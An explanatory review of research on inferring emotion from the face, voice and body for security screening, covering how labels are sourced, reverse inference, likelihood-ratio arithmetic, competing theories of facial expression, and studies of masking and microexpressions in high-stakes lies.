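# Facial expression and voice as signals of emotion: how far they can be masked, and what follows for security screening

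## What is affect recognition, and why is it used in security?

Affect recognition means inferring a person's emotional state from signals that others can measure. A computer program with a camera can do it, and so can a trained officer watching people approach a checkpoint. The usual signals are facial movements, qualities of the voice, and bodily changes such as sweating or a faster pulse.

Security agencies became interested in affect recognition because they want to find dangerous people as well as dangerous objects. They hope that someone planning harm will be afraid or tense, and that the fear will show. From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) stationed officers at airports across the country to look for "behaviors indicative of stress, fear, or deception", according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit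 office. The TSA called what it was ultimately looking for "mal-intent". The European Union's AI Act also links emotion with intention. Its Recital 18 defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. Software that only detects a smile falls outside the definition, unless someone uses the smile to infer what the person feels.

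### Feeling, expression and arousal

Michalska and Díaz (2025), in *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence*, start with the example of a passenger on a turbulent flight who feels afraid, may cry out, and has a pounding heart and quick breath. The everyday word "fear" covers all of these separate parts. Felt emotion is the passenger's own experience, which nobody else can observe directly. Expression is what other people can see and hear, such as widened eyes or a shaky voice. Arousal is how activated the passenger is, whatever the emotion.

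Researchers describe emotions either by category (fear, anger, happiness) or by position on two scales, arousal and valence, the latter running from unpleasant to pleasant. Anger and excitement both involve high arousal but differ in valence, as Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues (2025) point out in *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference*, a survey of the recordings engineers use to train affect-recognition software. At an airport, an instrument that measures only arousal therefore cannot distinguish a frightened traveller from one who is excited about a holiday.

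According to many theories of emotion, feeling, expression and bodily response rise and fall together. Psychologists call the degree to which this happens coherence. Michalska and Díaz describe the evidence for it as mixed, with many studies finding weak coherence or none. Some theorists think weak coherence is normal because people constantly regulate their emotions. *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* describes the position of others, who think the brain builds a feeling from bodily sensations, the situation and the person's goals, and who also expect coherence to be modest. If either group is right, measuring one part of an emotion gives only partial information about the others.

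### What the sensors measure

Behavioural signals come mainly from the face, but also from the voice, and people can at least partly control the muscles that produce both. Two nerve systems drive the face, one activated by genuine feeling and the other under voluntary control, and in most people they work together (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025, *Faking It Isn't Making It*). The most commonly measured property of the voice is fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, which listeners hear as pitch. A higher pitch may accompany stress, but it may equally accompany excitement, and Schneider and colleagues consider sound alone not enough to recognise emotion accurately.

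Physiological signals come largely from the autonomic nervous system, which runs the heart, lungs and glands without conscious instruction. Its sympathetic branch readies the body for a threat and its parasympathetic branch calms it. The main measures differ in what they register:

- Skin conductance rises when sweat glands on the palms and soles become active. It reflects the sympathetic branch alone, and a response peaks four to six seconds after the event that set it off.
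- Heart rate depends on both branches. A faster pulse can mean more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity, or both, and exercise also raises it.
- Breathing is easy to record with a sensor on the chest, and it also alters the rhythm of the heart.
- Skin temperature shifts with blood flow, which a thermal camera can pick up from a distance.
- Brain activity reaches electrodes on the scalp as faint electrical patterns, the electroencephalogram or EEG. This is the most cumbersome measure of the five.

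Measuring most of these once required contact with the body. Researchers now also estimate some of them from ordinary video of the face, and *CAST-Phys* (2025) is a collection of recordings made for that purpose.

Physiological signals are attractive for security because people are thought to have less control over them than over outward expression. A person with something to hide has a reason to suppress emotion (show nothing) or mask it (cover one emotion with a display of another, such as a smile over fear). In *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that masking makes outward expression unreliable, and they describe physiological signals as difficult to control consciously. Schneider and colleagues call them "difficult to fake". Both remarks are background assumptions in papers about other subjects, so they show what engineers commonly believe but are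 not evidence that the belief is true.

### How a recogniser works

A recogniser turns a recording into a word or a number in four stages. Take a camera pointed at a traveller's face.

A camera first records a stream of images, and software finds the face in each one. The software then extracts features, the measurements that later stages use. For faces, the standard vocabulary is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks every expression into action units, each one a visible muscle movement, such as raising the inner brow or pulling up the corners of the lips. The software records the traveller's face as a list of action units with a strength for each. For a voice, the list would contain fundamental frequency, loudness, speaking rate and similar quantities.

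The list then goes to a classifier, a program that has learned from many examples which combinations of features tend to go with which emotion. In the last stage, the classifier produces a label, such as "fear", or a score for arousal. Many newer systems merge the middle stages. A neural network takes in the raw images or sound and finds useful features itself, as Yin and colleagues explain, which often improves the match with the examples but makes it harder to see what the match depends on. An officer with a checklist follows much the same steps by eye.

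The first two stages do not involve emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of research on the face, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) say that commercial products detect facial movements, not emotional expressions. The classifier learns emotion labels from its training examples, so its output depends heavily on who labelled them.

### Where the labels come from

Developers can get emotion labels in three ways. They can ask actors to pose an emotion and label each picture with that emotion, ask observers what emotion they think a recording shows, or ask the people in the recordings what they felt.

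Posed faces long dominated research because they are convenient. Dawel and colleagues report that four sources of mostly posed photographs appeared in two-thirds of face perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020. For some of these sets, posers were told how to move their faces, for example to wrinkle the nose and let the lips part, without hearing an emotion named. The resulting picture was labelled "disgust", though the person may have felt none. Dawel and colleagues also had 16 people rate how genuine the expressions looked in a large sample of the pictures. Averaged over the four sources, 60% of the fear faces and 68% of the anger faces were rated on the fake side of the scale, compared with 7% of the happy ones. Using professional actors does not solve the problem. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying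 emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found moderately consistent and distinctive faces for only three of 13 emotion categories: fear, happiness and surprise.

Observers are the most common source of emotion labels. Of the 25 datasets that Schneider and colleagues reviewed, 13 rely on outside observers alone and six combine observers' labels with self-reports. Often there is no alternative, because researchers can't ask the people in images gathered from the web how they felt. But an observer's label records how a face looks. If ten observers agree that a man looks angry, their agreement shows only that he looks angry to people like them, and he may be concentrating. Barrett and colleagues complain that researchers routinely report such agreement as "accuracy". Dawel and colleagues add that agreement is high even for emoticons, which have no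 emotions.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested how far observers' labels of emotion in speech can differ from speakers' own. They trained a voice model on podcast clips that observers had labelled, then ran it on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own arousal and valence straight after talking. Their measure of agreement is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. For arousal, the model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings, a respectable result on unfamiliar recordings, but 0.03 against the speakers' own. The gap was smaller for valence, where the scores were 0.42 and 0.26.

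The human observers' ratings of arousal did not match the speakers' ratings either, so the fault was not only in the model. Part of the gap may come from the design, because each speaker gave one rating for about two minutes of talk, while observers rated segments of some 12 seconds. On a set of acted conversations, where the actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, the model's arousal score fell only from 0.61 to 0.53. A language model working from transcripts reached 0.8 on valence for the monologues that it had itself judged to matter most to the speakers. The result is still awkward for security, because fear and stress are states of high arousal, and the observer-trained model's estimates of arousal in unscripted speech did not match what speakers said they felt.

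Models' descriptions of emotion in images also match outside observers' descriptions more closely than people's own, though the gap is smaller. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model that interprets images and text described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had a similarity of 0.86 to those of outside observers in one study and 0.69 to the participants' own in a second study.

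Self-reports are also imperfect. People forget, exaggerate or play down what they felt, and some describe their feelings poorly. A person under suspicion also has a motive to lie. No source of labels measures the feeling directly, so a product's advertised accuracy means little to a buyer who doesn't know which source the developer used.

### From signal to emotion, and from emotion to intent

Barrett and colleagues use the term reverse inference for cases where someone, such as a security agent, concludes that a person is angry because they scowl. The agent needs the probability that a person is angry given a scowl, written p[anger | scowl], which is different from the probability that an angry person scowls. Even if every angry person scowled, a scowl would be weak evidence of anger as long as puzzled and short-sighted people scowled too. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that a facial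 movement should be treated as the expression of an emotion only if it occurs reliably when people have the emotion and seldom when they do not. This pattern should also hold across situations and cultures, and there should be independent evidence that the person has the emotion.

Security screeners must then infer deception or hostile intent from the emotion. Research on emotion cannot justify this inference, because the link depends on who is afraid in a given place and why. GAO cites a 2008 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, which found no scientific evidence for using signals of fear or nervousness to infer a person's future behaviour or intent.

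A woman who is afraid of flying might be on her way to a funeral she cannot miss. Her heart is racing, she is breathing too fast, and she has asked two members of staff about the weather. *Aviophobia and its relationship to stress and epileptic-like symptoms* (Laker, Bob and Riethof, 2026) lists all of these among the signs of the condition. An officer who concludes that she is afraid is right. If the officer then concludes that she is dangerous, the mistake is entirely in inferring intent from fear. A sharper camera or a better classifier would not correct it, because it would only make the officer more certain that she is afraid.

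She is not a rare case. Laker and colleagues cite a survey of 2,117 Americans in which 17% said they were afraid of flying. Fewer would stand out at a checkpoint, since a stricter survey put the lifetime rate of the phobia at 2.9%. Sufferers also tend to be calmer at boarding than in mid-flight. But travellers also worry about missed connections, immigration officers and sick relatives. The inference can fail in the other direction too, because an attacker who feels calm has no fear to detect.

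### Measuring what a flag is worth

Three numbers describe how well any such test works. Sensitivity is the share of the people being sought that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of everyone else that it flags. Dividing sensitivity by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a flag should raise suspicion.

Suppose that a camera system looks for fear among 200 travellers, of whom 100 are afraid and 100 are not. It flags 60 of the frightened and 20 of the others. Its sensitivity is 60%, its false-alarm rate is 20%, and its likelihood ratio is 3. To use that figure, take the odds that a traveller is afraid before the test and multiply by the ratio:

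odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, because 60 of the 80 flagged travellers are afraid and 20 are not. When the people sought are very rare, the odds after a flag can stay very low even with a high likelihood ratio. Sensitivity alone is a poor guide, because a system that flagged all 200 travellers would have a sensitivity of 100% but a likelihood ratio of 1, and its flags would carry no information.

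A signal is weak if its likelihood ratio is near 1. This may be because it is only loosely tied to the emotion, because people can control it, or both.

The same arithmetic shows how much weaker the system is as a test for hostile intent than as a test for fear. The system above flags 60% of frightened travellers and 20% of calm ones. If half of all hostile travellers and a fifth of harmless ones are afraid at the checkpoint (these figures are invented), it will flag 40% of the hostile travellers and 28% of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio for hostility is therefore about 1.4, compared with 3 for fear. Even a perfect detector of fear could not exceed a ratio of 2.5 for hostility (50% divided by 20%).

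If the hostile travellers mask their fear well enough that the system catches only 30% of the frightened ones, it flags 25% of the hostile group. It still flags 28% of the harmless travellers, who have less reason to mask their fear. The likelihood ratio falls to about 0.9, so a flag is now very slight evidence that a traveller is harmless.

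## How closely does the face follow feeling when nothing is being hidden?

Flagging travellers by their facial expressions can be no more reliable than the link between expression and feeling. If frightened people seldom look frightened even when they have no reason to hide it, someone who wants to look calm may have little to suppress. Psychologists have disagreed about the strength of that link since the 1960s, partly because they disagree about what facial expressions are for.

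### Three theories of the face

Basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman and his mentor Silvan Tomkins developed in the late 1960s, holds that evolution gave humans a small set of distinct emotions, each with its own characteristic face. The original list was anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In fear, for example, the upper eyelids go up, and either the brows go up too or the lips stretch sideways. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) quotes Ekman's claim that when someone feels an emotion and is not disguising it, "his or her face appears the same no matter who that person is".

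Few researchers would put it so strongly now. In current versions of the theory, the characteristic face is a prototype, and real expressions vary around it. When someone smiles in anger, basic emotion theorists attribute the smile to something other than the anger, such as display rules (social conventions about who may show which emotion to whom). The theory still depends on the prototype appearing regularly. Barrett and colleagues compare this assumption to recognising a person by a fingerprint.

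Constructionists, the best known of whom is Lisa Feldman Barrett, expect the facial expression of an emotion to usually vary. They think the brain fits each instance of anger to the situation, so an angry person might scowl, widen their eyes or even laugh. In their view, these are all equally genuine, because anger has no single true expression.

Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view goes further and removes emotion from the explanation. Patterson and his co-authors, including Fridlund, describe facial expressions as tools for influencing other people. In their account, a scowl serves to press someone to submit, a pout to ask for help, and a wide-eyed gasp to head off an attack by signalling that the person is about to give way, and people can make any of these faces whatever they feel. The idea comes from research on animal signals, where biologists concluded that no animal would last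 long if it kept giving signals that harmed it.

If an officer saw a traveller gasp, wide-eyed, a basic emotion theorist would suspect fear. A constructionist would want to know what had just happened to the traveller, and Fridlund would ask what the traveller wanted from the officer.

### How often the predicted face appears

In a 2019 review, Barrett and four co-authors from different theoretical traditions asked whether people make the predicted faces regularly enough for anyone to read emotion from them. They looked at reliability (how often the face appears with the emotion, in effect its sensitivity), specificity (how rarely the face appears without the emotion) and whether the findings generalise across situations and populations. They treated rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

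The link between anger and scowling is weak. Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, according to the Association for Psychological Science's press release for the review, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. A later paper from Barrett's group puts the figure at about 30%. At either rate, a camera that looked for scowls would miss most angry people.

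Most of the numbers behind this judgement come from Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, who pooled the results of experiments that provoked an emotion and recorded the face. The version that Barrett and colleagues used covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. The predicted facial expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion.

How often people show the facial expression predicted for an emotion they feel depends on how strictly expressions are counted. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) first included only studies that had looked for the complete expression, coded muscle by muscle. On average, it appeared in about one emotional episode in eight (0.13). When they also counted partial expressions, such as raised brows without the rest of the surprised face, the average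 rose to 0.23. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

Patterson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people misjudged whether their faces showed surprise. Participants walked down a bare corridor to a laboratory, did some tasks and left by the same door. While they were inside, the experimenters used movable walls to replace the corridor with a small bright green room containing a red office chair. Almost everyone said they were surprised and thought their faces had shown it, but only 5% had made the expression predicted for surprise.

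Fear matters more for security, but the evidence that it shows on the face is no better. In an early version of the meta-analysis, which covered 37 articles, people made the predicted expression more often than chance for every emotion tested except fear.

Individual studies that find a close link have also been hard to replicate. In 1994 Rosenberg and Ekman showed people emotional films, had them report their feelings moment by moment, and found that the reports corresponded to their facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues contrast that result with a 1997 experiment by Fernández-Dols and three co-authors, as an example of how poorly such findings replicate.

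*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on the meta-analysis, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. According to the comment, the association is 50% larger than the typical effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects from earlier reviews of social and personality psychology. It also argues that the meta-analysis would have found a stronger link if it had not excluded some studies, such as those that followed the same person through several emotions.

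Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it. That is a respectable result by the standards of social psychology, and it rules out the idea that faces have nothing to do with feelings. But it means that the two measures share 9% of their variation (0.30 squared). The true link may be somewhat stronger, though nobody knows by how much, because these studies mostly rely on self-reports, and errors in the reports would weaken the correlation.

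### What else a scowl can mean

Specificity is harder to judge, because most studies never recorded how often people made the predicted face without the emotion. People can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile when they are not happy, although psychologists long regarded it as the mark of real happiness. This smile raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as well as lifting the lips. Happy people also often don't produce it. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 did so in the first and 25 of 119 in the second. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being, as Fridlund's theory would predict.

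The most complete figures on specificity come from actors. For *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Tuan Le Mau and colleagues used 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given well-known actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. A Northeastern University news article about the study, *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI*, adds that the scenes contained no emotion words, so nothing prompted the actors to use a stereotypical expression.

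The researchers asked 839 people to rate which emotions each scene would provoke, without seeing the photographs. Three trained coders then listed the muscle movements in every face by hand, because software systematically miscoded some of them. Actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenes, and half of all their scowls were in scenes that were not about anger.

By these figures, about 38 of the 128 angry scenes had scowls. If another 38 scowls were in the remaining 476 scenes, the false-alarm rate was about 8% and the likelihood ratio was a little under 4. A scowl was therefore evidence of anger and raised the odds from roughly 1:4 to even, but the odds got that high only because more than a fifth of the scenes were angry to begin with.

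When Le Mau and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 444 most intense scenes, the predicted faces appeared no more reliably. For each predicted face, the share of its appearances that accompanied a different emotion rose from 58% to 77% on average, perhaps because intense scenes tend to provoke several emotions at once.

They also tested how much the face contributes when an observer knows the situation. One group rated the faces alone, and another rated each face together with its scene. The combined ratings correlated more closely with ratings of the scene alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). *Context Reconsidered* gives the well-known example of a close-up of a woman's face, whose meaning changes once the reader learns that she is Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. An officer watching strangers in a queue sees their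 faces but has to guess what they are reacting to.

The photographs show actors posing for a book rather than people caught in an emotion, and they leave out movement. But acting should, if anything, make the predicted faces more likely, since an actor's job is to make feelings easy to recognise.

### Does the pattern hold across cultures?

The classic evidence for universal expressions comes from Papua New Guinea, where Ekman asked Fore people to show how they would look in situations such as the death of a child. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review of the field, reports that Americans recognised these poses with high accuracy, but the figures Barrett and colleagues give are more mixed. Thirty-four American students watched videotapes of nine Fore posers and chose among six emotion words. They picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for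 happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. The result for fear is about what guessing would produce.

Later fieldwork on fear contradicted the theory more strongly. Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat. An officer who had learned to read faces there would see the same traveller as an aggressor.

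Nearly all the cross-cultural work tests how people pose or label facial expressions, so it doesn't show what people in remote societies do with their faces when they are actually frightened. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured this.

Posed expressions make the link between face and feeling look tidier than it is. Researchers asked students in Canada and Gabon, and in a separate study students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States, to pose the faces they believed they made when feeling each emotion. The poses for fear, anger and surprise matched the predicted ones moderately to strongly. Fear was also among the more consistent categories in Le Mau's photographs. People in many countries evidently share an idea of what a frightened face looks like and can produce it on request, but they don't seem to make it very often when they are afraid. Software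 trained on poses therefore learns to recognise a face that most frightened travellers may never show.

### A test with a camera running

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, tried emotion software on people who had every reason to react. They put 32 participants in a moving simulator as passengers of a self-driving car. The car took a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign, driving either calmly or aggressively, and in some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Throughout the ride, participants turned a knob between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable). A webcam filmed their faces and electrodes on their fingers recorded skin conductance.

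As intended, the comfort people reported with the knob fell as the car cornered and braked, and fell furthest when the aggressive car met the pedestrian. The researchers ran the facial software on that condition alone, because a reaction was most likely there, and had usable data for 24 people. For 15 of them, the software registered a neutral face throughout both runs. Eight of the other nine showed a "happy" expression, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, which the researchers suggest was relief. Four of the nine showed surprise. Fear was never the dominant label and made up 0.19% of the software's total score.

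The software may have been partly to blame. It often mistakes fear for sadness or surprise, the room was dim, the webcam sat above eye level, and some participants wore bulky eye-tracking glasses. But the researchers also watched the recordings themselves and found no visible reactions that the program had missed. For the most part, there was nothing on the faces to detect. (A rival program with excellent published scores did worse. It labelled everyone neutral, including researchers who were pulling exaggerated faces at it.)

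The experiment shows that people can report marked discomfort, with no motive to hide it, while their faces stay blank. It does not show that the software missed 24 cases of fear, because the knob measured discomfort, the participants knew they were in a simulator, and many said they had enjoyed it. Skin conductance did distinguish the aggressive rides from the calm ones, though van Elburg and colleagues note that it responds similarly to motion sickness and mental effort. Two earlier driving studies that they cite also detected no fear. In one of them, the software classed 94% of more than 31,000 images of passengers as neutral.

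### Regularities in crowds and judgements about individuals

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied to the 2019 review in the same journal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, they argue that most scientists find facial expressions meaningful even without a one-to-one match to six emotions. They propose studying more than six stock expressions and measuring the head, body and voice along with the face, to capture expressions such as an embarrassed smile. This is a fair criticism of much of the evidence above, because an angry person who does not scowl may be showing anger in some other consistent way that the experiments did not measure.

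Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry meaning, but argue that this meaning varies more with context than people assume. The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and neither defends the simple code, in which a scowl means anger and a gasp means fear, that a checklist or a basic classifier needs.

Large studies do find regularities. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, tens of thousands of people in six countries mimicked facial expressions and gave the meanings they attached to them. A neural network identified 28 distinct dimensions of expression in the data, and 63% of their meaning carried over between countries. This is good evidence that people in different countries share a fairly rich set of expressions and meanings, but the study did not measure how often people who feel afraid make a frightened face.

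Even a very large study of real behaviour would not settle what a single traveller's face reveals. Suppose researchers checked several million videos and found an open-mouthed expression in 6% of clips that showed fireworks and 3% of clips that did not. With so many videos, chance could not explain the difference. But 94% of the fireworks clips would still lack the expression, and it would be only twice as common in those clips as in the others, a likelihood ratio of 2. Adding more videos would make the estimate of that ratio more precise without raising it. If one clip in ten showed fireworks, a clip with the expression would still have less than a one-in-five chance of showing them.

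Suppose that one traveller in 50 at an airport is angry, and that angry travellers are nearly 4 times as likely to scowl as the others, the same ratio as in the photographs of actors. About 7% of the travellers who scowl would then be angry.

Links between facial expressions and contexts have another weakness as a guide to screening. They help an observer tell one situation from another, such as a wedding from a funeral, but everyone in a security queue is in much the same situation, and the officer wants to know how those people differ.

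## How well can people hide or fake emotion on the face?

Most people in those experiments had no reason to hide what they felt, but a smuggler has one, and so does a nervous flyer who would be embarrassed to look frightened. How well either can hide it depends partly on how the brain controls the face.

### Two routes to the facial muscles

Neurologists can sometimes separate deliberate smiles from spontaneous ones with a test described in *Emotional facial palsy* (Miele, Lavorgna and colleagues, 2022). The doctor asks the patient to show their teeth, and later tells a funny story. Patients with emotional facial palsy can smile evenly on request, but one side of the face stays weak when something amuses them. The reverse is more common, and occurs after some strokes. These patients cannot smile evenly on request but still do so when amused.

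Brain damage can remove voluntary facial movement and spare emotional expression, or the reverse, so the two must use at least partly separate routes. According to the review *Cortical control of facial expression* (Müri, 2015), voluntary commands come mainly from the primary motor cortex and its neighbours. Emotional expressions depend more on the cingulate motor areas, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, which receive signals from the amygdala and other structures involved in emotion. Both routes end at the facial nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that drives the muscles. Even brainstem damage can disable one kind of movement and spare the other, so Müri concludes that the routes stay separate until they reach the nucleus. He also concludes that this separation is why nobody can produce a genuine emotional expression at will.

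Recent work on monkeys suggests that emotion and deliberate control of the face are already mixed in the cortex. *Facial gestures are enacted through a cortical hierarchy* (Ianni, Vázquez and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from single cells in four regions of the macaque cortex. The monkeys were making threatening faces, smacking their lips or chewing, according to Rockefeller University's *How the brain creates facial expressions*. All the regions took part in all the movements, whereas the old division predicted that the inner regions would handle the social gestures and the outer ones the chewing. Patients who can smile only on request are still evidence of some separation between emotional and deliberate control.

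People also control the upper and lower halves of the face differently. The primary motor cortex sends much of its output to the lower face, whose muscles people use all day for talking and eating. The brow gets more of its input from the inner surface of the brain, including an area with strong connections from the amygdala. A stroke that damages the primary motor cortex on one side therefore tends to paralyse the opposite side of the mouth and spare the forehead. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (Adolphs, 2026) gives the usual conclusion that people have considerably more voluntary control over the lower face, while the upper face is more engaged in genuine emotion. A frightened traveller should therefore find it easier to fake a smile than to keep the brow still.

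### Display rules and the inhibition hypothesis

Everyone gets practice at hiding and faking emotion, because display rules require it. A guest who dislikes a present is expected to look pleased. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* (Burgoon, 2018) lists four ways of managing an expression: neutralising (suppressing) it, minimising it, exaggerating it, or masking it with a different one. A traveller whose bag is being searched might neutralise fear by going blank, minimise it to mild concern, exaggerate surprise when the officer finds something, or mask fear with indignation. People can also simulate an emotion when they feel nothing in particular.

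Charles Darwin doubted that people could fully control their facial expressions. In 1872 he wrote that the facial muscles "least obedient to the will" might betray an emotion while the person kept the rest of the body in check. *Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke and Porter, 2012) splits this idea, now called the inhibition hypothesis, into two claims. One is that people cannot completely suppress some of the muscle movements that go with strong emotion, so a hidden emotion should leak onto the face. The other is that people cannot make certain movements on purpose when they don't feel the emotion, so a faked expression should lack those movements.

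Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen revived the hypothesis in 1969 and added the claim that made it famous, that a hidden emotion can appear across the whole face as a microexpression, lasting between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, before the person suppresses it. Ernest Haggard and Kenneth Isaacs had already noticed something similar while running films of psychotherapy sessions slowly and backwards. Occasionally a patient's face went from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, too fast for the researchers to see at normal speed.

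The time limits used to define microexpressions had little evidence to support them. Matsumoto and Hwang (2018) point out in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* that no published study had provoked emotions, timed the resulting brief expressions and shown that they came from concealment. The original films ran at 24 frames a second, so a single frame lasted longer than the 1/25 of a second that the definition allows.

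### Trying to keep a straight face

By the time researchers tested facial control under questioning, several experiments had asked people to act as though they felt nothing while watching emotional films. The participants showed less emotion but did not eliminate it. Hurley and Frank (2011), in *Executing Facial Control During Deception Situations*, wanted to know whether someone who had picked up a tip from television, such as "don't raise your eyebrows", could follow it in an interrogation. (Hurley worked for the TSA by the time the paper appeared.)

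Researchers told 60 students either to steal a pair of cinema tickets from an envelope or to leave them there. Every student then denied the theft, truthfully or not, to an interviewer with military experience. Those he believed would get tickets, and the rest would have to fill in a long, boring questionnaire. A third of the students were told not to smile and a third not to raise their eyebrows, because the interviewer would supposedly take the movement as a sign of lying. The others got no instructions about their faces. Coders then examined the video at 30 frames a second and compared each student's answers about the tickets with their answers to harmless opening questions.

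Nobody stopped smiling altogether. Liars told not to smile still smiled for 66% of the time during the accusation, down from 83% in the opening questions, and truth-tellers did about the same. Of the 20 students told to keep their eyebrows down, 19 raised them at least once. Students told to control their brows also smiled less, and those told not to smile also moved their brows less. Most of those given an instruction wrongly believed that they had stayed poker-faced throughout, just as people in the green room study wrongly thought they had looked surprised.

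Hurley and Frank also concluded that the lower face was easier to control, because smiling fell by 13 percentage points and brow-raising by only 6. These figures don't really settle the question, because the students began by smiling 85% of the time and raising their brows 19% of the time, so they had far more smiling to cut. As a proportion, smiling fell by about a sixth and brow-raising by about a third. They warn that the low starting level of brow-raising may have distorted the comparison. The anatomical case that the brow is harder to control is better than the evidence from this experiment.

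The students had no training, practice or feedback, and the threat of a dull questionnaire is much milder than the threat of prison. Being unable to stop smiling didn't show that a student was lying, since the truthful students couldn't stop either.

### How often a hidden emotion shows

Porter and ten Brinke (2008), in *Reading Between the Lies*, looked for leaked emotion. They showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures and asked them to respond with a genuine or deceptive expression. To deceive, people simulated an emotion while looking at a neutral picture, kept a blank face, or masked one emotion with another. The researchers examined all 104,550 frames of the resulting 697 expressions, which lasted about five seconds each.

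In a study of 697 facial expressions, every participant showed an emotion inconsistent with the intended one at least once. These inconsistencies were more common in masked expressions than in genuine ones, and people found negative emotions harder to fake than happiness. The results are good evidence for Darwin's claim that people cannot fully suppress emotion on the face, but much weaker evidence for Ekman and Friesen's claim that hidden emotions appear as microexpressions, because the inconsistent emotions mostly lasted longer than a microexpression is supposed to. Microexpressions appeared in only 2% of the expressions (about 14) and came from 22% of the participants. None of them covered the whole face.

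Strong emotion seems to be harder to hide. In a follow-up that Burgoon summarises, Porter and two colleagues used pictures of high and low intensity, coded 1,711 expressions, and found that intense emotions leaked more when people tried to mask them. Expressions involving fear leaked the most and those involving happiness the least, which is encouraging for screeners trying to spot a frightened attacker. But again no full-face microexpression appeared, and only a quarter of the participants produced even a partial one.

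Viewing pictures on a screen is a mild test of concealment, so defenders of microexpressions can reasonably argue that a murderer would reveal more emotion than a student. In *Cry Me a River*, ten Brinke and Porter partly addressed this objection by studying some of the highest-stakes lies available to researchers. They collected television footage of 78 people pleading for the return of a missing relative. Courts later convicted 35 of them of involvement in the relative's death, on evidence such as DNA, security footage and confessions.

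Microexpressions were no more common among the murderers than among the honest relatives. The researchers looked most closely at the 52 pleas that included a direct appeal, for example to the kidnapper or the missing person. Half of these pleas came from murderers. Lower-face microexpressions appeared in four deceptive appeals and five honest ones, and upper-face microexpressions in two deceptive appeals and three honest ones. Full-face microexpressions, the kind Ekman and Friesen described, appeared only in the appeals of two honest relatives, as flashes of sadness.

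Longer expressions did differ between the murderers and the honest relatives. For *Darwin the Detective*, ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011) coded the same 52 appeals muscle by muscle. Grief raises the inner ends of the eyebrows, which is hard to do on purpose. Fourteen of the 26 murderers raised the whole brow instead, as in surprise, compared with four of the 26 honest relatives. Fifteen murderers and five honest relatives showed a smile that did not reach the eyes. Ten Brinke and colleagues interpret this smile as masking another emotion, and compare it with a 1988 experiment in which nurses hiding disgust smiled with the lower face alone.

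These are the best figures available for leakage in real, desperate lies, but the two groups differed in more than honesty. The murderers were mostly men, and 14 of the 26 had killed a spouse or partner. None of the honest relatives was pleading for a partner, and most were parents of a missing child. Some of the difference in their expressions may therefore come from comparing husbands with parents. The honest appeals were also almost twice as long, which gave any expression more time to appear. That may explain why more of the honest relatives turned down the corners of their mouths (22, against 13 of the murderers), since the share of time they spent doing so was not reliably higher.

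*Cry Me a River* also reports that a formula combining two facial cues with two features of the pleaders' language classified 90% of the 52 appeals correctly. The researchers had fitted the formula to the same 52 appeals, so it would almost certainly do worse on new ones. They call for tests on other samples and other kinds of lie.

### The smile that people were not supposed to be able to fake

The cheek raise in a Duchenne smile was the best-known candidate for a facial movement that people cannot make on purpose. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* cites an older estimate that only 20% of people could raise their cheeks deliberately.

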